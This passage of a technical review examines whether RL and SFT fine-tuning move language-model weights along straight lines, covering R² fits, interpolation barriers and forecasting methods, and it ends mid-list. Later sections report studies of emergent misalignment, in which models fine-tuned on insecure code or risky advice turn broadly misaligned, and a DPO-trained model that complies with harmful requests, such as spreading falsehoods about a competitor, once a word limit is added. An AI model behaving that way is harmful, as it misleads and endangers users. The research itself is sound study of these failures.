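Wang and colleagues took checkpoints from RLVR runs and fitted a straight line to each weight's value against the step number. The R² of each fit is the share of the weight's variation during training that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means that the weight changed at a constant rate. In their main run, which trained a 1.5B reasoning model on mathematics, the R² values clustered around 0.8, and over 70% of the weights were above 0.7, excluding weights that never changed.

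The experiments include 12 RL runs and one SFT run for comparison. The RL runs cover seven models of up to 32 billion parameters, three algorithms and several datasets, including one for instruction following. The median weight had an R² of 0.73 to 0.87 in the RL runs and 0.43 in the SFT run.

Outputs showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues had the base model write solutions to competition problems, then recorded the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token in those solutions. A straight line fitted to each token's log-probability across checkpoints had a median R² of 0.73 to 0.84 for RL and 0.34 for SFT. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, and the tokens whose log-probabilities changed most tended to follow a line most closely. These results are more relevant to behaviour than the weight measurements, since weights can change without much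 effect on what a model writes.

The comparison with SFT is less reliable. The text describes the SFT run as using the same base model, but the list of settings gives it a different model, a different dataset and a learning rate 1,000 times that of most of the RL runs. Any of these differences could have lowered its R².

### What R² can't distinguish

A low R² doesn't show that the path is curved. Suppose training follows an exactly straight path but slows down, so that the distance covered after a fraction u of the steps is proportional to 1 − e^(−ku). Every weight then has the same R², which depends only on how early the movement happens:

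| Share of the steps needed to cover 80% of the distance | R² of every weight |
| --- | --- |
| 80% (constant speed) | 1.00 |
| 42% | 0.83 |
| 21% | 0.58 |
| 13% | 0.42 |

The last row is close to the SFT run. Its weights could have moved in a constant direction, quickly at first and then slowly.

A fairly high R² doesn't show that there is a trend, either. A weight that takes random steps, with no tendency to go up or down, usually ends up some distance from where it began, and a sloping line fits part of that movement. In 1984, the economists Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang found that regressing a random walk without drift on time gives an average R² of about 0.44, however long the series. A direct calculation for a very long walk gives 0.43.

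The SFT run's median of 0.43 is therefore what we would expect if the weights had no consistent direction, but also if they followed a straight path and slowed down. A random walk gives about 0.44, so the RL figures should be compared with that value rather than with 0. They are well above it, which is evidence that most of the weights in those runs drifted in a consistent direction.

A measure that ignores speed would suit the argument about α better. At each checkpoint, researchers can compute the cosine similarity between the change so far, θ_t − θ_before, and the whole update, Δ. On a straight path, this similarity is 1 at every checkpoint, however fast training went. For a random walk in very many dimensions, it is √(t/T), where T is the total number of steps, so it is 0.71 at the halfway point. The distance from that halfway checkpoint to the line is half the length of Δ.

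### Why RLVR might keep its direction

Wang and colleagues tested three explanations for the high R² and rejected them all:

- **Small changes to the weights.** Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold also left the R² high, although accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test fell from 42% to 32%.
- **The optimiser's momentum.** Momentum could smooth the path, but with a simpler optimiser that has none, the median R² was still 0.81.
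- **SFT before RL.** A run that started RL directly from a base model had a median of 0.87, the highest of all.

The proposed explanation is that most of each update is noise that cancels out over many steps. RLVR gives every token of an answer the same credit, depending on whether the final result is right, so it penalizes useful steps in failed answers and rewards mistakes in successful ones. The rest of the update comes from patterns that recur in successful answers, which push the weights in the same direction throughout training.

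They report that single gradients have a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of movement. Even a common part this small can add up over many steps. Suppose that every step has length 1, of which 0.03 always points the same way and the rest is random. After 100 steps, the common part has moved the weights by 3 and the random part by about 10. After 1,000 steps, the common part has moved them by 30 and the random part by about 32. The path's direction would therefore become steadier in longer runs, but even after 1,000 steps the random part would account for about half of the squared distance.

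To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT by reversing the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens, which pushed the model away from some of the correct text. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582. A version that kept a random opening part of each example and reversed the sign for some examples gave 0.568. With too much noise, the R² fell again.

This shows that noise can raise R², but perhaps by changing the speed of learning. Reversing some signs cancels part of the average gradient, which should slow learning. In the table above, R² rises from 0.42 to 0.58 when a straight path takes 21% of the steps instead of 13% to cover most of its distance. That is about the same rise as in the experiment, with no change in direction. Comparing the cosines with and without noise would separate the effects of speed and direction. The noisy SFT runs also had a lower R² than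 every RL run, so this kind of noise doesn't reproduce the whole difference between SFT and RL.

### The theorem and its assumption

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof for GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0. Let φ(y) be the gradient of the log-probability of response y at the starting weights, which is the direction that makes y more likely. Let v be the average of φ over correct responses, and p the share of responses that are correct. GRPO subtracts the average reward p from each reward and divides by the standard deviation σ = √(p(1 − p)). At the starting weights, the expected gradient is

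g = (1/σ) · average of (reward − p)φ = (p/σ)v

The subtracted part drops out because φ averages to zero over all responses. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so they can't all rise together.

The theorem then limits how far g can depart from the direction v once the weights have moved a distance d:

|g − (p/σ)v| ≤ (K + 2κ)d/σ + 2CLd²/σ

K is large if different correct responses pull the weights in different directions. κ limits how fast φ changes as the weights move, C limits the curvature of the response probabilities, and L is the greatest length of φ. If all four are small enough, RL keeps pushing the weights in the same direction v.

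The result describes the direction of training, not its speed. As the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, the factor p/σ, which equals √(p/(1 − p)), rises from 0.5 to 2, so the expected gradient could become four times as long without changing direction.

The theorem depends mainly on κ being small. This means assuming the tangent regime, in which the gradients hardly change during training, so the theorem already assumes much of what makes a straight path likely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in very long runs. The bound also grows with distance, so it is weakest late in training. Because g is the expected gradient, with the noise already averaged out, the proof would also hold for a training signal without noise, so it gives a reason for the direction to stay constant but doesn't show that noise is the cause.

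### One direction for each block of weights

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on mathematics with GRPO for 500 steps and saved a checkpoint at every step. For each weight tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix), they found the single direction that best accounts for its changes over all the steps. They then replaced every tensor's change with its component along that direction. At every stage of training, the resulting models kept nearly all of the real checkpoints' accuracy gains.

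The component's size also grew almost in proportion to the step number, with an R² above 0.98 for most tensors. RELEX, a forecasting method based on this finding, estimates the direction from an early part of the run, fits a line to the component's size and extends that line. The table shows percentage accuracy on the MATH test. The forecasts for step 500 use the first 75 steps, or the first 100 for the largest model.

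| Model | Base | Full training | RELEX | Extrapolation of raw weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 87.2 |

The agreement at 1.5B is less impressive than it looks. Forecasts from 50, 100 and 125 steps reached 70.4% to 70.9%, so 75 steps happened to be the best of the four choices. Also, little of the accuracy gain remained after step 100. The RELEX model for that step already reached 67.8%, with 84% of the full gain, although its weights had moved only about a fifth of the way to the forecast for step 500. Accuracy can therefore rise early even when the weights move at a constant speed.

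The forecast weights were also far from the real ones. At step 500, the forecast update for the 1.5B model had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the real update and was 2.7 times as long. Two models can evidently have the same accuracy with very different weights, so matching accuracy doesn't establish that training followed the forecast line. Wei and colleagues draw the path in raw weights as a curve, which becomes nearly straight only after they project it onto the leading direction. They regard the part this discards as noise.

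*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a related method, AlphaRL, which uses the strongest singular direction of each update matrix, as the auditing experiments do. AlphaRL recomputes this direction at every checkpoint, so the direction can change during training. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper attributes over 99% of the gain in reasoning to the leading directions and describes their growth as linear. In *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026), as Wei and colleagues describe it, Chen and colleagues argue instead that the leading direction need not evolve linearly, and they train a separate model to predict a nonlinear path.

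### The same analysis of a random walk

Choosing the best direction first makes a high R² likely, so a value above 0.98 is weaker evidence of a straight path than it sounds. For a random walk in very many dimensions, with no preferred direction, the same procedure picks a direction that the walk happened to move along. The component in that direction grows like the first quarter of a sine wave, sin(πt/2T), which rises the whole time, and a straight line fits it with an R² of 0.96.

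The other measurements of the 1.5B model allow a fuller comparison. The forecasts here all use the first 75 steps:

| | Straight path at constant speed | Random walk | Measured by Wei and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R² of the leading component against the step number | 1 | 0.96 | above 0.98 for most tensors |
| Leading direction's share of the variation in the five strongest | 100% | 84% | 81%, in one tensor |
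| Cosine of forecast and real update, step 100 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Cosine of forecast and real update, step 500 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Length of forecast update relative to the real one, step 500 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

By geometry alone, this run looks much more like a random walk than a straight line. But moving further along the leading direction raised accuracy, which moving in a random direction probably would not do. The most likely explanation is the mixture described earlier, in which a small common part changes the behaviour and noise makes up most of the distance. Wang and colleagues' main run lasted at least 1,200 steps, long enough for the common part to stand out more, which may be why its individual weights follow straight lines so well.

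For the argument about α, this means a checkpoint's weights can be far from the line while its behaviour still resembles that of a point on it, provided the noise has little effect on that behaviour. Wei and colleagues' models without the noise support this for accuracy in mathematics. Someone studying sycophancy would have to repeat the test, because changes that don't affect whether an answer is right may well affect its tone.

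### How long a forecast lasts

If training moves in a constant direction, forecasts should also stay accurate far ahead. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the first 300 steps of a run, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at the forecast for about step 900. They attribute the later decline to errors in the estimated slopes, which grow with the distance extrapolated. When they alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated steps, the model passed 38% after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100. Regular correction would help whether the first estimate was noisy or the right direction had changed, so this result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

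Wei and colleagues' longest forecasts suggest that estimation error isn't the only problem, because observing more steps should reduce that error but doesn't always improve the forecast. When they observed 125 steps instead of 50, the score of the forecast for step 1,000 rose from 22.7% to 85.6% for Qwen3-8B but fell from 78.3% to 50.9% for Qwen3-4B. They conclude that the leading direction is more stable in some models than in others. Their real runs stopped at step 500, so nobody knows how a real model would have scored at step 1,000.

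Wang and colleagues also saw the weights stop moving in a straight line near entropy collapse, when a model stops varying its answers, though they can't say which comes first. Their forecasts based on logits beat the real late checkpoints on all four benchmarks they used, by 4.2% on average, probably because the real run had begun to deteriorate. That is useful for building a better model, but it means the forecasts no longer described what training did.

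### Early movement

Other evidence seems to contradict constant speed. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) followed RL from step 20 to step 960 in two 8B models. Most of the distance from the starting weights accumulated in the first 200 to 400 steps, and then it leveled off. In one model, the attention weights had reached 80% of their final distance by step 400. Over the whole run, the share of weights that had changed by more than 1% grew from about 1.5% to between 5% and 6%.

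This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' figures, because R² is not very sensitive to a slowdown of this size. A straight path that covers 80% of its distance by step 400 of 960 still gives an R² of 0.83, which is within their range for RL.

Distance from the starting point can't show by itself whether the path turns. It levels off if the weights nearly stop, but also if they keep moving at the same distance from that point. The growing share of changed weights fits both cases, because even on a straight path, weights with smaller changes cross the 1% threshold later. Results from Runwal and colleagues show how little can be inferred from distance. They ran RL both from base models and from models that had first gone through mid-training, an extra stage on selected mathematics, code and science text. The distance curves were nearly identical, yet RL from the base models left AIME scores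 near zero.

They also tested models interpolated along straight lines from the base model to the mid-trained model, and from there to the RL model. For Granite 3.3, the share of mathematics problems solved rose steadily from 17% for the base model to 76% for the mid-trained model and 80% for the RL model. They describe this as performance along the training path, but the intermediate models were produced by interpolation rather than training. Plotting the saved RL checkpoints on the same axes would have shown whether their performance matched that of the interpolated models.

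*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT and GRPO runs that both start from OLMo 2 7B Instruct and use the same mathematics questions. Rajani and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the starting model at 20 checkpoints of each run. It rose steeply early in SFT and then levelled off, while under GRPO it grew gradually to a much lower plateau. This supports the suspicion that SFT's low R² reflects early movement, but SFT's learning rate was about 50 times as high as GRPO's, which Rajani and colleagues call an important confound.

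### Features that come and go

The evidence most at odds with a straight RL path comes from the model's internal activity. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with SFT and with GRPO from the same base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They compared five checkpoints of each run with the base model using a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the internal activity of two models with a shared set of features. Each feature gets a score for how specific it is to the trained model rather than the base.

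At each checkpoint, they listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Under SFT, many features from the first list stayed on the later ones. Under RL, the lists for neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no features until late in training. They found the same contrast in two Qwen models and a Llama model.

If RL moved the weights in a constant direction and the network responded linearly, the same features should have changed throughout training, by increasing amounts. A complete turnover in which features changed would mean that the direction changed or that the response was far from linear. It also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that internal activations changed almost exactly in proportion to the step number.

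But the turnover may come from the method. Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn elsewhere in the paper that features with the same number in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. This should affect SFT too, but RL is more exposed to it. Few features were strongly specific to the RL model, so many of its top 50 scored barely higher than the features below them, and slight differences between crosscoders could reshuffle the list. SFT produced many features that were almost entirely specific to the trained model, and these would stay at the top. Training two crosscoders on the same RL checkpoint would show how much turnover the method alone produces. Training a single crosscoder on all the checkpoints together would avoid the matching problem.

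### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the findings make sense if SFT moves the weights a long way early on and then makes smaller adjustments, while RL moves them a short way over a long time, with a weak common direction and a lot of noise. SFT would then have a low R², a KL divergence that soon levels off, and features that persist. RL would have a higher R² per weight, slower growth in KL, and features whose ranking is easily disturbed. If this is right, SFT and RL differ mainly in speed and noise, and SFT's path could even be the straighter of the two.

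The account is still a guess for SFT, because none of these studies reports the cosine between SFT's intermediate and final updates. They also don't cover preference tuning. Wang and colleagues leave open whether RLHF behaves like RLVR, and DPO could differ from both. For SFT and RL, researchers could start with Rajani and colleagues' 20 checkpoints per run, since computing the cosines requires no further training. For preference tuning, they would first need a run with saved intermediate checkpoints.

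## Evidence that the shape of the line can mislead

Experiments on networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned language models show that researchers can't safely infer from a smooth curve that a stage made one gradual change, or from a bump or a jump that something abrupt happened during training. Researchers may draw such conclusions from the shape of the line when they can't follow the path that training took.

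### Measuring a barrier

Take two models with weights θ_1 and θ_2, let L be the loss, and let s be the share of the second model in a mix. The height of the barrier between them is

max over s of { L((1 − s)θ_1 + sθ_2) − [(1 − s)L(θ_1) + sL(θ_2)] }, with s between 0 and 1

The square bracket is the loss the mix would have if loss changed at a constant rate along the line. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, give this formula and credit it to earlier work by Entezari and colleagues. Suppose the two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.60:

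| Share of the second model, s | Loss of the mix | Loss at a constant rate | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

On this grid, the barrier is 0.40.

The barrier formula can miss a bump in the loss. If the loss along the line is 1.0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 1.0, the barrier is zero because no mix is worse than the end models, even though the loss doubles in the middle. Juneja and colleagues therefore also use the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the line. In this example it is 0.3, measured between the second and fourth points.

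Other papers define "barrier" differently, so two studies can disagree about whether a line has one even when their measurements agree. Vlaar and Frankle count any stretch where the loss rises as a barrier. If the loss stays at 2.3 until s = 0.75 and then drops to 0.1, the line has no barrier by their definition, but the formula gives a barrier of at least 2.3 − 0.65 = 1.65.

### Lines that start from random weights

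Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) drew lines from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights and found that the loss usually fell the whole way. They concluded that such tasks are relatively easy to optimise. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found that they could break this pattern at will. They trained many small image classifiers and counted how often the loss rose somewhere along the line. The table shows the percentage of runs, with 4 to 24 runs in each cell:

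| Training method | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Plain gradient descent, batch normalisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| Adam | 0 | 0 | no successful runs | no successful runs |
| Adam, batch normalisation | 17 | 83 | 100 | 100 |

Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and batch normalisation rescales a layer's activity using statistics of the current batch. All the networks in the table reached a low training loss, so a rise along the line didn't mean that training had been difficult.

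Lucas and colleagues found that networks whose weights moved further were more likely to show a rise in loss along the line, and that their outputs followed a more curved path as the weights moved along it. For squared error, they prove that the loss must fall throughout if the outputs turn by less than 90° in total on the way to the target. The proof covers a single output path, but in their experiments they averaged over a dataset, and the average loss can fall steadily while the loss on some examples goes up and down.

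In another of their experiments, when the loss fell steadily along the line from a network's own starting weights, it also did so from random weights that the training run had never used. A steady fall is therefore weak evidence of what happened during the run.

Vlaar and Frankle tested whether the line's shape at least predicts how good the trained model is. They changed one aspect of training at a time, mostly with an image classifier called ResNet-18, and compared the line with the accuracy on new images:

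- With a fixed learning rate of 0.1 or 0.001, the loss fell steadily. With 0.01 it did not, and that network was the most accurate of the three.
- The amount of weight decay that gave the best accuracy produced a loss that stayed flat until close to the trained end. A smaller amount produced a steady fall and lower accuracy.
- Training on less data gave a steady fall and lower accuracy.
- Starting a new run from the top of a barrier gave a steady fall and higher accuracy.

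The learning-rate result also counts against distance as a general explanation, because the network trained at the highest rate should have travelled furthest. Larger distances did accompany rises in the loss in the experiments of Lucas and colleagues, but this can't be applied as a rule to a new model.

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains the long flat stretch that many modern networks show. A classifier's last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to the score of each class. If training starts from weights close to zero, each layer's weights at α are about α times their trained values. The part of the output that depends on the input passes through all r layers, so it shrinks to α^r times its final size, while the bias shrinks only to α times its final size.

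Suppose that in the trained network the input gives the right class a lead of 10, and the biases favour a different class by 1. At α, the right class wins only if

10α^r > α

With 5 layers, that happens above α = 0.56, and with 10 layers, above α = 0.77. Below that point, the network assigns every image to the class with the largest bias, so its accuracy is no better than guessing. This class needn't be more common in the data. They prove for a simplified network that the class learned last ends up with the largest bias. In networks trained without biases, the plateau in the error became much shorter or disappeared.

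This explanation does not involve the timing or difficulty of training. The network at α = 0.5 has half of every weight change, but the parts of the network that use those changes respond at different rates. A behaviour's absence until α = 0.8 therefore does not show that the last fifth of the update contains it.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

The bias explanation probably doesn't apply to fine-tuned models. At α = 0.5, a ten-layer network whose weights started near zero passes on about 0.1% of its trained signal, since 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. A fine-tuned model's layers have weights W + αD, where W is the weights before the stage, which are already large and useful, and D is the comparatively small change made during the stage. At α = 0.5, the model keeps all of W and adds half of D.

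Lucas and colleagues found that networks whose weights moved only a short way consistently showed a steady fall in loss along the line, as a second-order expansion of the loss predicts. This also gives some reassurance about preference tuning and RLVR, which usually move the weights much less than training from scratch does. It is less reassuring for OLMo 3's SFT updates, which are much larger.

Vlaar and Frankle found that starting from a pre-trained image network removed the plateau and gave a steady fall. But they also cut the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 for the pre-trained networks, and a fixed rate of 0.001 had given a steady fall even from random weights. Pre-training may well help, but this comparison isn't direct evidence about fine-tuning because it doesn't separate the effect of pre-training from that of the learning rate.

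The warnings about averages, optimiser settings and the quality of the trained model apply at any distance.

### Barriers between fine-tuned classifiers

Juneja and colleagues found that some text models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network are not linearly connected. Researchers had expected such models to be connected, mostly because image classifiers were. The study compared copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

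The models performed similarly on ordinary test questions, so Juneja and colleagues used a diagnostic set in which word overlap is misleading to tell them apart. For example, "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat" share their main words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. Some models wrongly predicted that the second sentence followed in pairs like this, and others didn't.

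The loss on ordinary questions stayed low on lines between two models that both relied on word overlap, or that both didn't, but there was a barrier on lines between one model of each kind. When Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by convexity gap, without using the diagnostic set, the groups predicted the diagnostic scores much better than the sharpness of each model's minimum did. They found similar groups among models trained to recognise duplicate questions. During that training, models near the edge of a group sometimes moved towards the other group, while models near the centre became more firmly attached to their own group.

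The barrier in these experiments revealed a difference in strategy that ordinary accuracy did not show, but that difference came from the seed, since every run had the same data and objective. A researcher who trained one model on each of two datasets and found a barrier between them could easily have blamed the data.

The models without a barrier between them didn't have identical strategies either. The group that avoided the word-overlap error tended to make a different one, treating any grammatical unit of the first sentence as implied by it. Behaviour can also change along a line that has no barrier. Within the group that relied on word overlap, models in the middle of a line had lower loss on the diagnostic set than the models at its ends, though not always higher accuracy.

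Each BERT model also had its own random classification layer, so the runs didn't share a complete starting checkpoint. Successive training stages of a language model usually do, which should make barriers less likely.

### Six losses on the same data

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, looked at recent language models. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one set of mathematics solutions written by a stronger model, using six losses:

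| Loss | What it does with the solutions | Cosine with the SFT update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | Imitates all of them | 1 |
| RFT | Imitates only the correct ones | 0.98 |
| RIFT | Weights each one by its reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Compares each reward with the average for the same problem | about 0.74 |
| DFT | Weights each token by the probability the model gives it | 0.57 |
| DPO | Learns from pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution | about 0.06 |

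SFT, RFT and RIFT produced almost the same update, so discarding or reweighting wrong solutions made little difference to the direction. DPO's update was nearly at right angles to theirs. Nikolich and colleagues report a sharp barrier between the RIFT and DPO models, but found none on the lines they tested among the other five.

The measurements don't establish either that preference tuning works by a different mechanism from SFT or that the line from an SFT model to a preference-tuned one passes through broken models.

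The angle between two updates can mislead, because nearly orthogonal updates can still lead to practically the same solution. When Nikolich and colleagues trained the same SFT loss with two seeds, the cosine between the updates was 0.07 at DPO's learning rate and 0.36 at a rate 100 times higher. Yet the loss halfway between the two models was within 0.004 of the expected value.

This happens because LoRA writes the change to each matrix as a product BA. A picks out directions in the layer's input, and B determines what the layer adds to its output. A starts with random values and changes little at a low learning rate, so the update depends on different input directions for each seed. Nikolich and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the strongest singular directions across seeds. The output directions had a cosine of 0.99, and the input directions had a cosine of 0.07.

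DPO differed from SFT in the opposite way. Its input directions were fairly similar to SFT's, with cosines of 0.66 to 0.70, partly because both runs started from the same A, but its output directions had a cosine of only 0.11. This difference in output directions is better evidence than the overall angle that DPO changed something different. The preference loss might not be the cause, though, because DPO also used a learning rate ten times lower than the other methods' and trained on about 1,800 pairs instead of 75,000 solutions. For SFT, a tenfold change in learning rate alone lowered the cosine to about 0.55.

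The barrier is weaker evidence than the angle. Nikolich and colleagues give losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64 on the second half of the line from RIFT to DPO. The last figure is the loss of the DPO model itself, so these numbers only climb towards the higher end. RIFT's own loss was 2.25. If the three figures belong to DPO shares of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the formula gives:

| Share of DPO | Loss | Loss at a constant rate | Excess |
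| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.82 | 5.45 | −1.63 |
| 0.75 | 7.06 | 7.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 8.64 | 8.64 | 0 |

There is hardly any barrier on these points. The convexity gap is larger, about 0.8 between the middle of the line and the DPO model, so the loss bends, but it doesn't rise above the loss of both end models.

The loss is also an odd measure, because it is computed on the bare final answer, placed directly after the question. The DPO model writes long solutions before it answers, so it assigns an immediate answer a very low probability. It had the worst loss on the line even though it was the most accurate of the six models, solving 93.5% of the GSM8K problems against 87 to 88% for the others. Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge that length affects the measure, but still conclude that interpolation destroys the solution. Scoring full solutions written by the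 mixed models would test that conclusion.

A simpler explanation for the rising loss is that moving along the line from RIFT to DPO mostly removes what RIFT taught, perhaps including its shorter way of answering. DPO's update was about a thirteenth as long as the others, so RIFT's own update accounts for over 99% of the squared distance between the two models. The line is therefore almost the same as one from RIFT back to the starting model, which solved 94% of the problems before any of this training. Measuring the loss on the line from RIFT to the starting model would serve as a control.

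All six models started from the same checkpoint, whereas DPO normally starts from the SFT model. A barrier between parallel SFT and DPO runs would therefore be weak evidence about the line from an SFT checkpoint to the DPO model trained from it, because that line covers only the DPO update. Zheng and colleagues' Zephyr models, for example, improved at a nearly constant rate along and beyond such a line. To compare the two objectives fairly, researchers would have to match learning rates and data, train each objective with several seeds, and check whether the differences between objectives exceed those between seeds.

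### Jumps along α and jumps in training

Emergent misalignment, which Goodfire induced with bad medical advice, looks like a good place to look for sudden changes. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built small examples of it, which they call model organisms, using a rank-one LoRA adapter. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 work identified a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes.

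A rank-one adapter changes a matrix by

ΔW = k·b·aᵀ

where k is a fixed scale, a is an input direction and b is an output direction. Multiplying k by α applies α times the update, so scaling an adapter is ordinary interpolation or extrapolation. It can't recreate the order in which training built the adapter. Suppose that training first moves b along a direction p, which teaches the model to give bad financial advice, and later along q, which makes it misbehave everywhere. The finished adapter has b = p + q. The checkpoints show bad advice first and general misbehaviour later, perhaps abruptly. Every model on the line contains p and q in equal parts, so the two behaviours may well grow together.

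Rao and colleagues looked for the transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and compared each short move of the adapter with the next, as the 2025 work had done to detect a turn. In one run the adapter turned sharply at about step 200, but the turn didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. Later phases changed the behaviour without a comparable turn. However, as described, the turn occurred in a rank-one adapter while the misalignment rates came from a run with larger adapters, which makes the negative result less clear.

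Rao and colleagues also found an apparent jump that came from the data. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to restore the model's good behaviour, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After matching the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked the change across checkpoints in larger models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, and measured misalignment as the difference between the two versions' average scores on 240 prompts. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds tested. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had made 93% of its progress at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, but the difference stayed near zero until that step and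 then grew quickly.

The onset varied a good deal. The last checkpoint without a significant difference was step 24 in one run of Qwen3-235B and step 12 in another. The step at which a difference is first detected also depends on the size of the test. If a difference grows by 0.05 at every step, a test with a standard error of 0.1 detects it at step 4, and one with a standard error of 0.2 detects it at step 8. A late first detection therefore doesn't by itself show that the difference started late, though the steep part of the DeepSeek curve needs some other explanation.

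Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual relationship. In most of their runs, misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. They also varied the learning-rate schedule for one model and dataset to see whether a run could learn the narrow task equally well with less general misalignment, but found no meaningful difference.

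Schreiber and Goldstein's late onset is compatible with this. If every halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, misalignment keeps growing after the score on the narrow task has almost reached its ceiling. But some traits seem to appear in sequence. *Emergent Misalignment*, which evaluated every checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reports that in medical fine-tuning the rise in hallucination came about 18 to 22 checkpoints before the rise in malicious behaviour.

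Training thus has no consistent sudden event that a jump along α could reflect. The switch that Wu and colleagues found between two Qwen models can't reflect one either, since neither model was trained from the other.

A jump along α could also come from a threshold in the measure. Rao and colleagues, for example, count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 out of 100. If the underlying scores also jump, the network may be responding abruptly to the update, but that doesn't show that anything abrupt happened during training.

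Testing the saved checkpoints can show where the delay came from. If the DeepSeek checkpoint with 93% of the task progress isn't misaligned but the interpolated model with the same task score is, the delay came from the path of training and doesn't appear along the interpolated line.

### Smooth lines with more than one cause

People make the opposite mistake when a curve is smooth. In the example from earlier, a model agrees with its users' mistakes 20% of the time after SFT and 40% after preference tuning. Suppose the rate rises in a perfectly straight line between them. The stage might have had one effect that grows with α, but it might equally have had two:

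| α | Extra agreement from a more polite tone, in points | Extra agreement from doubting correct answers, in points | Total rate, in % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

It would be a coincidence for the tone to stop mattering halfway, just as the doubt begins. But two causes that both grow steadily would also add up to a straight line, without any coincidence. Scoring tone and changed answers separately would distinguish the two causes. Applying the update to only some layers might also distinguish them, if they depend on different layers.

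A smooth curve for the behaviour a stage was meant to teach also doesn't show what else the update does. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to misbehave on one topic can learn to do so generally or only on that topic. Ordinary fine-tuning produces the general version, which has a lower loss and is more robust to perturbation. Adding a KL penalty produces the narrow version. If the topic were medicine, the rate of bad medical advice could rise smoothly with α for either update, so telling them apart would require questions about other subjects.

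## Checks by retraining, data removal and repeated runs

To find out how a model would have turned out if a stage had used other data or started from another checkpoint, a researcher can train that model and test it. The answer doesn't depend on whether training resembles the straight line, but this method requires at least one more training run.

### Removing data and rerunning DPO

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigates a harmful side effect of preference tuning in OLMo 2 7B. The SFT and DPO models both refuse certain harmful requests, but the DPO model often complies if the request also contains a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, while the SFT model still refuses. When asked to spread false information about a competitor, the DPO model never complied without the word limit and complied in 95% of attempts with it.

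The two checkpoints are enough to show that the DPO stage caused this, since no other training came between them. They don't show which of the 378,000 preference pairs were responsible. Goodfire searched for those pairs in three steps:

1. They collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO model complied, and only with the formatting instruction. They ran both models' responses through the SFT model and subtracted its average internal activity on the refusal from that on the harmful answer. The mean of these differences is a vector that represents the behaviour.
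2. For every preference pair, they computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and the rejected response.
3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful prompts, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Goodfire changed the data in several ways, reran DPO from the same SFT checkpoint each time, and tested the new models on 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 responses to each:

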